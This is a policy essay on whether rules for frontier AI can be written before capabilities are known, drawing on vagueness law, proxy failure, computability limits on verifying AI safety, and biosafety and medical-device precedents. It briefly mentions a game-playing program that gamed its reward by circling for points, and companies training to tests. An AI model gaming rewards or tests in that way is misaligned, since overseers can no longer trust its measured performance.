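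The drawback of a standard is that a court applies it after the event. That is tolerable when a car is dented, because an insurer can pay for the damage. But a court that ruled in 2029 that a company had acted unreasonably in 2027 could not take back a model whose weights had been public for two years.

An agency can sometimes avoid this by filling in a rule's details after the statute passes but before the duty applies. For example, the European Commission can designate a model below the EU's compute threshold, which makes the company subject to additional duties. The legislature did not have to foresee the model, and the company still learns of its duties before it can break them.

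Criminal law leaves less room for this. American courts can strike down a criminal statute as "void for vagueness" if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) explains that the Supreme Court considers arbitrary enforcement the more important problem. Such challenges are hard to win, because courts presume that Acts of Congress are valid and read them narrowly where that would cure the vagueness.

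Courts have still struck down some statutes as too vague. Federal law imposed longer sentences on certain offenders with three earlier "violent felonies", which included any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The Supreme Court struck that clause down in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, judges had to imagine an ordinary case of each crime, estimate how dangerous it was, and then decide how much danger was enough. The Court distinguished this from applying an imprecise standard of risk to what a defendant had actually done. It also held that a few clear cases do not save a vague law. It had earlier voided a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, although charging $1,000 for a pound of sugar would surely have broken it.

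The Sanders-Casar bill might face a similar challenge, because it defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. A judge would have to imagine how the technology might develop and decide how likely superintelligence had to be. The list of six traits would help the prosecution, but "greatly accelerate" is also a matter of degree. Under *Johnson*, the definition could still be too vague even though an unattended research loop would clearly qualify.

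One case listed by the Congressional Research Service also makes the comparison with drug law look weaker. A court found the ban on "substantially similar" substances too vague to apply to particular defendants, because scientists had no consensus on whether their chemical was similar to a banned one. Experts can make a loose definition workable only where they broadly agree, and they do not yet agree on how much of AI research a model has automated.

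Most laws on frontier AI carry fines rather than prison sentences, and courts tolerate more vagueness in such laws. *Reforming Variable Vagueness* (Rice) recounts that in *Hoffman Estates* (1982) the Supreme Court allowed less precision in civil laws, in economic regulation, and in laws that require proof of intent or knowledge. McCarl (2014) adds that courts routinely reject vagueness challenges to economic regulation even when it carries criminal penalties. That may help the Sanders-Casar bill too, although 20 years in prison is a heavy penalty for an economic offense.

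The first premise is therefore roughly right for criminal offences but too strong for civil duties. A company with a legal department can comply with a duty to report "significant" results, especially if it can first ask the regulator what the word means.

### Not knowing which ability will come

The second premise confuses not knowing which ability will appear with not knowing whether any will. A developer may know that its next model is likely to have some unforeseen ability without knowing which one. To take invented figures, a new model might have 200 possible dangerous abilities, each with a 1 per cent chance of appearing. Any particular ability is unlikely to appear, but if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is 87 per cent.

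In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues warned that dangerous abilities could arise unpredictably in AI models, though they did not know which ones would. Forecasters then underestimated how high models would score on hacking tests by the end of 2025. A developer who had read the warning would not have known to expect that particular error, but could reasonably have prepared for one like it.

Patent law already covers things that legislators could not have listed in advance, because an invention must be new to be patented. Examiners compare each invention with the "prior art", which is roughly what was public by a certain date. Similarly, a rule based on an AI developer's own forecast would require the developer to report any serious result outside that forecast. The developer could tell when it had to report even though the statute named no specific ability.

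The comparison is imperfect because a developer writes its own forecast and could pad it, whereas an inventor does not write the prior art. Someone would also have to define "serious". And the duty could begin only when somebody noticed the ability, so it would not cover a skill that no tester or user had found. These difficulties are real, but they concern honesty and detection, so they do not support the second premise, that such a rule cannot even be stated.

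Lawmakers who do not know which ability a model will gain are limited in what they can require. A company whose model can design toxins needs different safeguards from one whose model can hack into banks, so lawmakers cannot choose the safeguards in advance. They can impose only duties that make sense in either case, such as requiring the company to notify a regulator and delay wider access.

### How proxies come apart from the danger

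The third premise has the longest history. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The usual, simpler version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Under the "80 percent rule" in American hiring guidance, for example, a company should hire applicants from protected groups at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for the majority group. If it hires half of its majority applicants, it should hire at least 40 per cent of applicants from protected groups. The rule is a sensible way to notice possible discrimination, but Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns that a company that builds the 80 per cent threshold strictly into an algorithm may end up with something like a quota, which anti-discrimination law discourages.

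AI tests are under the same pressure. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, 2026) describes entire development pipelines organised around public tests and safety audits. When a test stops being useful, the usual response is to build a better one, which Gasser thinks treats a general pattern as a series of local faults. A regulator could watch for the pattern by keeping a second set of questions secret. If scores rise much faster on the published set than on the secret one, companies are probably training for the test.

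Proxies can also fail without anyone gaming them. An article from the Institute for Law & AI, *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, covers both kinds of failure. The authors borrow the term "misspecification" from AI safety research, where a standard example is a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. The researchers rewarded points instead of winning, and the program learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses. A law is misspecified in their sense when it relies on a proxy that does not serve its purpose. Several of their cases concern new technology:

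| Law | Proxy | What went wrong | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons "in orbit" | Soviet missiles could enter an orbital path and come down before completing a circuit | Until a new agreement in 1979 |
| US export limits on supercomputers, 1990s | Operations per second | Ordinary computers became as fast, and buyers could link them together | Nearly seven years |
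| US Audio Home Recording Act, 1992 | Devices that copy "digital musical recordings" | The definition left out music on computer drives, so MP3 players escaped | The gap made the act obsolete within six years |
| Nevada's driverless car law, 2011 | Cars that use "artificial intelligence" to drive themselves | It covered ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance | Until legislators replaced it soon afterwards |
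| US limits on AI chips for China, 2022 | Chip specifications | Nvidia sold modified chips that stayed within the limits | About a year |

These failures are common enough that a drafter should expect one. They do not show that every proxy fails, because the authors chose cases in which something had gone wrong. The authors consider these cases representative, but they did not compare how often rules fail in other fields.

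Another of the paper's cases counts against the premise, because a broadly worded law covered a method of piracy that its drafters had not imagined. In 1998, Congress banned technology for breaking the encryption on copyrighted works, expecting people to use physical "black boxes". Pirates used free software instead, but the ban still applied because Congress had written "any technology, product, service, device". The paper counts this as misspecification because the ban also restricted the publication of computer code, which raised serious free-speech problems that nobody had foreseen.

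A proxy that becomes outdated can still be useful if someone replaces it in time. The US government raised its supercomputer threshold from 195 million operations a second in 1991 to 85 billion in 2000, roughly doubling it every year. If such a threshold were reviewed every three years, it would be wrong by a factor of about eight just before each review. A threshold tied to METR's time horizons, which have been doubling every four months, would be wrong by the same factor after one year. California's annual review of its definitions would therefore be no better for such a threshold than a review every three years was for supercomputers.

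*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule regularly, and letting agencies change it quickly. It acknowledges that little research exists on whether purpose clauses work, and that agencies often treat periodic reviews as paperwork. Fast changes are possible, though. The Commerce Department was slow to decide to tighten the chip limits, but when it did so in October 2023, it waived the usual 30-day wait, and the new rule took effect within a week.

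The third premise is probably true of any proxy left unrevised for long enough. But it supports the conclusion only if proxies fail faster than anyone can repair them, and whether they do depends on the proxy and the agency. Speed limits have stayed useful for a century because cars still cause more damage at higher speeds. A rule about who can start a large training run might similarly outlast a rule about test scores, because that access will matter whatever the model is good at.

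### Whether fast progress leaves time to act

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what he called the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, few people in 1900 could have foreseen what cars would do to cities, and by 1970 the cities had grown up around cars.

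The dilemma is hard to escape if the danger becomes clear only after the technology is entrenched. If the danger becomes clear sooner, a government can act in the interval, provided that its procedures are quick enough. Very fast AI progress could shorten that interval by delaying recognition of the danger and speeding up entrenchment. In November 2026, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled. The acceleration had begun about a year earlier, and companies had spent that year making the models part of their work.

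Self-amplifying progress would make a fixed delay a steadily bigger problem. In the earlier calculation with *r* at 1.2 and a first doubling that takes six months, software quality doubles about five times in the first two years and about 13 times in the next two. A legislature that always took two years to respond would face a far larger change the second time, unless growth had flattened by then.

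Rapid development does not by itself make a model hard to withdraw, however. OpenAI shut down and encrypted the research model involved in the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. A company can do this because the model runs on computers it controls. If it publishes the weights, it immediately loses that ability, however long the model took to develop. Withdrawal also becomes harder more gradually, as customers come to rely on the model for their business and the developer comes to rely on it for research.

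Existing law also covers part of the gap. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how inventions from the printing press to generative AI have repeatedly prompted calls for new statutes, rules and agencies. But a company whose careless testing let a model damage a hospital's computers could already face a negligence lawsuit, even if no statute mentioned AI. Such lawsuits help people whose losses money can repair, but they do much less about a harm that would bankrupt the company, because the victims could not collect.

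Collingridge advised people who cannot foresee a technology's effects to prefer choices they can easily reverse, rather than give up on control. Under this advice, a government that knows little should look first at irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of a model that nobody has tested thoroughly. It would only need to recognise that it might later want to change its mind, not predict what the model could do. The same advice counts against a permanent ban, which is also hard to undo.

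### What computability theory rules out

A more technical objection is that a test for dangerous AI is mathematically impossible. It starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to any property of what a program computes. If some programs have the property and others do not, no program can correctly decide for all programs whether they have it.

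Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper that a journal published in 2021, applied this to harm. Their proof is short:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm can always tell whether running a given program will harm people.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that runs T and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T stops.
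4. Harm could therefore tell us whether T stops, for any T. Turing proved that no program can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

They also concluded from Rice's theorem that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived", because superintelligence is a property of the same kind. If so, no automatic test could apply the definitions in the American bills correctly to every possible program.

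The theorem rules out a single method that is always right about every possible program, including programs built to defeat it. Anyone can still check that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless, and the theorem does not imply that any particular model is impossible to assess.

An example used by Alfonseca and colleagues has since shown that individual cases can be settled even when no general method exists. A busy beaver is the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general method can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016, about 40 machines with five internal states were still unresolved. By 2024, an online collaboration had settled all of them and confirmed that the record-holder from 1989, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, was the five-state busy beaver. But the difficulty grows steeply with size. When Alfonseca and colleagues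 wrote, the six-state record-holder ran for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps, and a frontier model is far more complicated than either machine.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the theorem but propose working only with systems built to be checkable. If a developer starts with components it has proved safe and combines them in ways that preserve safety, the result is safe too. A model that always stops and takes inputs of fixed length can also be checked in principle by trying every input, so the barrier is the amount of computation required. An input of 300 bits, about 38 characters of plain text, would require roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ trials, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

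An easier option is a filter that inspects each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is writing a filter that can identify bad outputs. They also warn that putting a model in a loop, as developers do when they build agents, can remove the guarantee that the whole system stops. They propose a counter that forces it to stop after a set number of steps. Alfonseca and colleagues would object that restrictions like these exclude the systems people most want, since a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change has to take in the state of the world.

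Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to Melo and colleagues that checking one fixed system is possible in principle, though it may take impractically long. But he proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it modifies itself. Using a second AI to supervise the first does not help, because a supervisor capable of the job would be just as hard to verify.

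This is a good reason not to certify an unattended research loop once and leave it running. But if each successor needs its own check and approval before it runs, a regulator does not have to predict what the system will become. Checking each one would slow the company down, and ordinary tests would sometimes be wrong. But the theorem concerns proof and has no bearing on whether imperfect tests are worth having.

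Rice's theorem also applies only to what programs do. Gumbau Mezquita notes that facts about how a program is built, such as whether its description has at most 100 states, are decidable. Many legal triggers are facts about how a system is built or about what people did. An inspector can find out how much compute a training run used, whether an agent holds the password to a computing cluster, or whether an engineer switched off a log. These facts don't prove that a model is safe, but no theorem prevents a court from establishing them.

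A law could go further and allow only designs that somebody has proved safe. No theorem rules that out either, though the law would reject some safe systems because nobody had found a proof. At present it would also outlaw every frontier model, since developers cannot prove much about how their models will behave, so its supporters should defend it as a ban.

### What survives of the argument

The second premise is the weakest. It is true if "described" means "named", but a rule can refer to a gain without naming it, just as a patent statute covers inventions it doesn't name. The premise is false if "described" means "referred to at all". The third premise is better supported, but it shows only that a rule must be kept up to date.

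Even if all its premises are true, the argument does not rule out writing useful rules in advance. Speed limits also catch some harmless drivers and miss some dangerous ones. Whether a rule is worth having depends on how much harm its mistakes do. If ten models trigger a rule and only one is dangerous, a reporting duty that costs each company $100,000 costs $1 million per dangerous model found, while a six-month pause that costs each company $500 million costs $5 billion. A government might still think the pause worthwhile, but it would need much better evidence of danger.

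Having no rule also leads to mistakes. Kolt (2024) points out that leading AI companies face strong pressure to outpace one another and are unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harm their systems do. The alternative to a flawed law is to leave the decision with those companies, but critics who stop at the fourth step compare the flawed law with a perfect one.

The argument is still a serious objection to a permanent statute that lists dangerous capabilities, prescribes a safeguard for each and punishes violations with prison. The list would omit capabilities nobody had thought of, the tests would become outdated, and a court might find the offence too vague. The argument is much weaker against a civil duty that begins when a developer observes a capability it did not forecast, or against a limit on conduct that an inspector can observe.

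## Evidence from biology: experiments with unforeseen results

Biology is the closest existing case of regulating research by what it might produce. A scientist who alters a virus can make it more dangerous than she intended, so regulators have to decide how likely that outcome must be before a duty applies. An earlier generation of biologists tried writing their own rules, and the United States government has given five different answers since 2014.

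### The 1974 pause and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium common in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped.

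In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other researchers published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The group had no evidence that either kind was dangerous and wanted time to find out whether it was.

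Nobody is known to have broken the pause, although it had no legal force. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and some of the people best able to do them had signed the letter. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, supported the pause. Hardly any industry existed to object, since Genentech, the first prominent company built on the technique, did not open until 1976. The pause was also short, because the group had already called for a meeting to decide what should replace it.

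The letter's wording probably helped too, because it described experiments by the DNA they would combine. A researcher knew this in advance, so she could tell whether the request covered her work, even though nobody could predict what the result would do.

About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They decided that most recombinant DNA research could resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk. Moving DNA between bacteria that already exchange genes in nature needed little more than ordinary laboratory care. Work with DNA from warm-blooded animals needed a more secure laboratory and bacteria too weak to survive well outside it. A few experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens, were to be postponed.

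NIH turned these decisions into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its funding. It loosened them substantially from 1978, as tests suggested that the first estimates of risk had been too high. In one test, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus. By the early 1980s, most recombinant DNA experiments needed no special federal approval. The guidelines still exist, but NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research".

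Critics have long objected that the scientists at Asilomar judged their own work and excluded deliberate misuse from the discussion. Loosening the guidelines was also easier than tightening them would have been, because most of the people affected wanted them loosened. Still, Asilomar is good evidence that people can write a usable rule before they know what an experiment will produce, provided that the rule depends on what goes into the experiment and somebody keeps revising it.

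### Mousepox and bird flu

A rule of that kind works only if somebody recognises the ingredients as risky. In 2001, researchers in Canberra reported an experiment that had not looked dangerous to them. They wanted to control Australia's mouse plagues with a virus that would make mice infertile by turning their immune systems against their own eggs. They worked with mousepox, a relative of smallpox that does not infect people, and altered it in a way they expected to strengthen the immune response. The altered virus instead killed mice with a natural resistance to mousepox and about half of a group of vaccinated mice.

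The virus was no threat to people, but the worry was that somebody might make a similar change to smallpox and produce a disease that vaccines could not stop.

Two other Canberra immunologists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued later that year that earlier research had made the result predictable. If they were right, a rule about results that scientists can anticipate would have to specify which scientists. A rule about unexpected AI capabilities also has to specify whose forecast counts.

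In 2011, two research groups, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another. The work prompted a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research, as Akst reported in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

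The ferret researchers had set out to learn whether the virus could acquire this ability, so anyone who read their proposals could have seen the danger. Most readers of a proposal for the mousepox experiment could not have. Both are now standard examples of gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen a new or stronger ability, but reviewing proposals works much better for experiments like the ferret studies than for those like the mousepox one.

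### Five versions of the American trigger

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for some gain-of-function projects. The pause covered research "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses better able to cause disease in mammals or spread among them through the air. Officials expected to have a permanent policy within a year, but the policy took three years.

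The wording immediately proved hard to interpret. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall pointed out in Scientific American that viruses mutate all the time, so it was unclear how much deliberate mutation researchers could do before a more dangerous virus was "reasonably anticipated". The government replied that funding officers would settle this with researchers, grant by grant.

The second version was the *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), from NIH's parent department, Health and Human Services. It kept the phrase "reasonably anticipated" but changed what researchers had to anticipate. Proposals needed extra review if they were reasonably anticipated to "create, transfer, or use enhanced PPPs" (potential pandemic pathogens). A PPP had to be likely both to spread widely in humans and to cause serious illness or death. The framework excluded vaccine development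 and the monitoring of natural viruses. The agency that wanted to fund a project decided whether to refer it for review and did not have to follow the reviewers' recommendation.

The third version, published in May 2024, kept the phrase "reasonably anticipated" and was the first to define it. The definition covered outcomes that relevant experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", even if they were far from certain, but excluded those they considered possible but highly unlikely. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes the policy as covering more studies than before, though fewer than a 2023 proposal that had alarmed many scientists. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter rules, gave it an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). IFP, a think tank, thought the definition improved clarity but wanted a questionnaire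 for researchers and numerical thresholds for how contagious an altered respiratory virus could be.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order replacing it. On 7 May, NIH (2025) withdrew its instructions for applying the policy. The order dropped the phrase "reasonably anticipated" and covered research that could have significant consequences for society and that would "seek or achieve" any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible.

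The order's replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Research that could produce such an outcome needs approval from an independent review body, which must confirm that the ban does not apply.

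The line between banned and reviewable work therefore depends on whether a risk is "substantial", which the policy does not define. It does define what it means to have the potential for an outcome, in the words that the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated". If experts gave a project a 5 per cent chance of making a virus more transmissible, it would probably go to review. At 60 per cent it would probably be illegal to fund, and at 20 per cent the researcher would have to guess which rule applied.

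The seven outcomes also come almost unchanged from the 2017 framework. Under that framework, reviewers used them to identify proposals that deserved "extra care" after a funding agency had decided that a project involved an enhanced pandemic pathogen. The 2026 policy applies the same list to every biological agent and uses it to decide what to ban. The wording was precise enough to direct reviewers' attention, but now it has to separate legal grants from prohibited ones.

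### What the reviews and audits found

In 2014, NIH identified 21 projects that the funding pause covered. By September 2022, nearly five years after a new framework replaced the pause, the department had reviewed only three proposals under it, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by GAO, which conducts investigations for Congress. All three involved influenza and came from NIH's institute for infectious diseases. Two were projects from 2013 that the pause had interrupted. NIH funded the third after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen.

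The small number of projects reviewed, three, does not prove that dangerous projects escaped review. Researchers may have stopped proposing this kind of work, and few American agencies fund it. GAO complained that nobody could tell whether any had escaped, because the framework gave funding agencies no standard for "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that some people might take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". Suppose an agency receives 40 proposals, each with a 5 per cent chance of producing an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Under either reading it would refer none of them, although on average two would produce such a pathogen.

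NIH officials told the auditors that the criteria were well defined. But the infectious disease institute had written its own guidance on applying them, in which it told staff to refer a proposal if in doubt. According to GAO, the department was still working on a standard in March 2025.

The government's biosecurity advisory board similarly warned that the framework's definition could overlook risky research, since a pathogen had to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent (NSABB, 2023). For example, making a very contagious virus moderately more deadly might not qualify. Other critics complained that the reviews were largely secret and ignored research without government funding (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). The department kept reviewers' names confidential partly because some staff had received threats.

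One alternative is a list of pathogens. An earlier federal policy covered 15 of them, and officials who checked a few hundred projects under it found that only a handful needed special attention, according to Medical Xpress (2014). A laboratory can easily tell whether it holds a listed pathogen. But a list doesn't cover a new threat until someone adds it, and adding it can be burdensome. GAO found that officials had hesitated to put the virus that causes COVID-19 on a separate list of restricted pathogens, because every hospital and laboratory testing for it would then have faced inspections and extra reporting during the pandemic.

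The biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby preferred rules based on results. "The outcome is what matters," he said in Zimmer and Mueller (2023). Such rules can cover a pathogen that nobody has listed, but someone has to judge each project. The events of 2025 showed how much that judgment depends on who makes it.

After the executive order, NIH's leadership asked the infectious disease institute to list every project that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. The institute's staff compiled a list, then removed the projects they thought did not qualify. In a statement that appears in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called this inappropriate and said its principal deputy director had ordered the staff to submit the full list. The government eventually paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*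 (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the paused work concerned antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen. They may have been right about those projects, but NIH's leadership also had a point, since an institute that decides which of its own grants are dangerous has a conflict of interest. The number of affected projects rose from three to 40 partly because the definition was broader and partly because the people running the programmes no longer made the final decision.

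Both complaints have continued into 2026. The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down the broadly defined categories would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", as reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Lipsitch, who had liked the 2024 version, thought the new one could range in practice "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The paused projects cannot resume until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the reviews, and departments have until January 2027 to publish their guidance.

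A rule can be too strict and too lax at once, so complaints from both sides don't show that it is balanced. Texas A&M Bush School's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) found both problems in the federal rules as a whole, with "major gaps in some areas and overly burdensome requirements in others". A vague trigger makes this more likely, because a cautious university will stop harmless work while a careless one carries on with dangerous work.

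### The mousepox experiment under each version

These rules apply to research with American federal funding, so none of them would have bound the Canberra team. But suppose an American university had proposed the same experiment with a federal grant.

| Version | Words that set it off | When the team proposed the experiment | When the mice died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | "Reasonably anticipated" to enhance influenza, MERS or SARS viruses | No, wrong virus | No |
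| 2017 framework | "Reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced human pandemic pathogen | No, mousepox does not infect people | No |
| 2024 policy | "Reasonably anticipated" to have certain outcomes, for listed agents or potential human pandemic pathogens | Probably not | Probably not |
| 2025 order | "Seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes | Arguable | Probably |
| 2026 policy | "Seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven | Arguable | Probably, with a duty to stop and report |

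The first three versions would not have covered the experiment, mainly because mousepox was outside their scope. Even a perfect definition of "reasonably anticipated" would not have changed that.

The last two cover any biological agent, so the answer depends on the outcome. Before the experiment, a reviewer might have objected that making mice infertile is itself a harmful effect, and that the virus could damage the environment if it escaped. The rule would then have stopped the experiment for a reason unrelated to what went wrong. A reviewer who agreed with Müllbacher and Lobigs might also have seen a substantial risk of a deadlier virus, though the team did not.

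Once the mice died, it was clear that the altered virus had become more harmful and had defeated a vaccine, two of the seven outcomes. The remaining question is whether a mouse disease could have significant consequences for society. It probably could under the 2026 policy, because the main danger of the mousepox result was what it suggested about smallpox, and the policy's definition includes information hazards (knowledge that is dangerous to spread).

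### Duties that begin with the result

The word "achieves" lets the 2026 policy cover unexpected results. If research may meet the definition of banned research at any time, the lead scientist must halt it immediately and notify the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. The scientist and the university can lose their federal life sciences funding for up to five years for failure to "recognize and report unanticipated" research of this kind. By contrast, officials told GAO only that they "may require" funding agencies to tell them about unexpected outcomes under the 2017 framework.

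This duty applies even if nobody predicted the result. It also adds little burden when nothing goes wrong, because a laboratory has to stop only if it gets a dangerous result it did not expect. An advance review takes time for every project it covers, and the 2026 policy allows the independent body 90 days for each.

But the duty depends on scientists recognising an unexpected result and being willing to report it. The review body can audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their proposals carry no such risk, but those declarations cover only planned work. Discovering a result that someone had concealed would require a laboratory visit or a colleague willing to speak up.

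The policy also gives scientists a reason not to report banned outcomes. A researcher who reports one is telling the government that it may no longer fund her project. She can be penalized for failing to report, but the policy does not promise that reporting promptly will protect her other grants. She might therefore persuade herself that a worrying result was a fluke. The reporting duty would be more likely to work if the policy guaranteed that researchers who report honestly would not lose unrelated funding.

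A report also arrives after the dangerous thing exists. A report on the mousepox virus would still have been early enough to be useful, because the virus was in a laboratory and could not infect people. The authorities could have checked how it was stored and discussed how to publish the result. With a pathogen that infects humans, the first sign of an unexpected result might be a sick laboratory worker.

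NIH's current guidelines include a separate duty for accidents, which requires institutions to report significant problems within 30 days and certain exposures immediately (NIH, 2026). This duty is easier to apply than one that depends on whether a virus has become "more harmful", because a worker knows when she has pricked herself with a needle. But the two duties cover different dangers, since the mousepox result involved no accident.

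### How far the comparison with AI goes

The United States regulates pathogen research mostly through conditions on grants, which the government can set without a new law and enforce by withdrawing the money. According to the 2026 policy, stopping privately funded research of the same kind would need legislation. AI companies build frontier models with money from investors and customers, so a regulator would need a statute from the start.

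Biologists also change fewer things at once than AI developers do. A research proposal names a pathogen and describes what the scientists want to do to it, so a reviewer has something specific to assess. A training run can change a model's ability at thousands of tasks at once, and its plan may mention none of the dangerous ones. Surprises like the mousepox result are therefore likely to be more common in AI than planned results like those of the ferret work, which makes it less useful to review plans and more important to report results.

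Unexpected results are also harder to notice in AI systems. The Canberra team could hardly have overlooked dead mice in a vaccinated group, whereas a new hacking skill may stay hidden until somebody tests for it. A rule that requires AI developers to stop and report such results would also need to require testing for them.

The 1974 pause is an uncertain precedent too. Only a few companies can train a frontier model today, much as only a few laboratories could do Berg's experiments. But those laboratories had almost no commercial reason to continue, while AI companies have customers, shareholders and rivals. Biologists could also relax their precautions after testing the kinds of bacteria they wanted to use, because a harmless result was good evidence about later experiments with the same kinds. A safe record for one AI model is weaker evidence about the next, because the next is usually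 more capable.

AI is easier to control than an escaped virus in one respect, because a company that has kept a model's weights to itself can still switch the model off.

The biology rules largely do not cover the overlap between AI and biology. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even if it designs a new biological agent, unless the work involves certain foreign institutions or people. The ban applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The White House will convene a group to monitor developments in this area, but if an AI company discovered that its model could design a deadlier virus, the policy would not require it to stop work or report the finding.

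## Evidence from medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and trading systems

Engineers usually know more about a machine before they switch it on than biologists know about a virus they have just altered. But machines still surprise their makers, especially after someone changes them, so regulators have had to decide when a change or a surprise creates a new duty. The duty can begin when someone changes the system, when the system departs from its safety case (the written argument that persuaded the regulator to approve it), or when the system behaves abnormally, whatever the cause. American rules for medical software, aircraft, nuclear plants and stock trading combine these triggers in different ways.

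### Medical software that its makers expect to change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and a manufacturer that later makes a significant change usually has to apply again. This works for a hip implant, but the maker of a program that reads chest scans could improve it every few months by training it on more scans. According to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, the FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, up from fewer than 100 in 2018. Reviewing a new application for every update to each of these devices would leave the agency little time for other work.

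A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve updates to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, the method for developing and checking them, and their likely impact. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and once it has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

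Fibresolve, a device that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs without surgery, was updated in this way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions for the update. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that the device identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that the device clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The maker also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

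The fixed targets are a better safeguard than the comparison with the previous version. Suppose "not meaningfully worse" allows a loss of three percentage points. Five updates could each lose three points among older patients, for a total of 15, while the device still met its overall targets. Small changes could add up in the same way under any rule that compares each AI model only with the one before it.

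*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found these plans in 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (17 per cent), and more than half of the 28 were in radiology. The low share is weak evidence of how useful the plans are, because the FDA did not publish its final guidance until 4 December 2024 (Foley & Lardner, *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*). The share may have risen since.

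A manufacturer with a plan must still file a new application for some changes, and Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* notes that the guidance explains when. These include any change the plan doesn't describe and any new intended use. If retraining happened to make a program for detecting lung scarring good at spotting tumours, its maker could not sell it for that purpose under the old authorisation.

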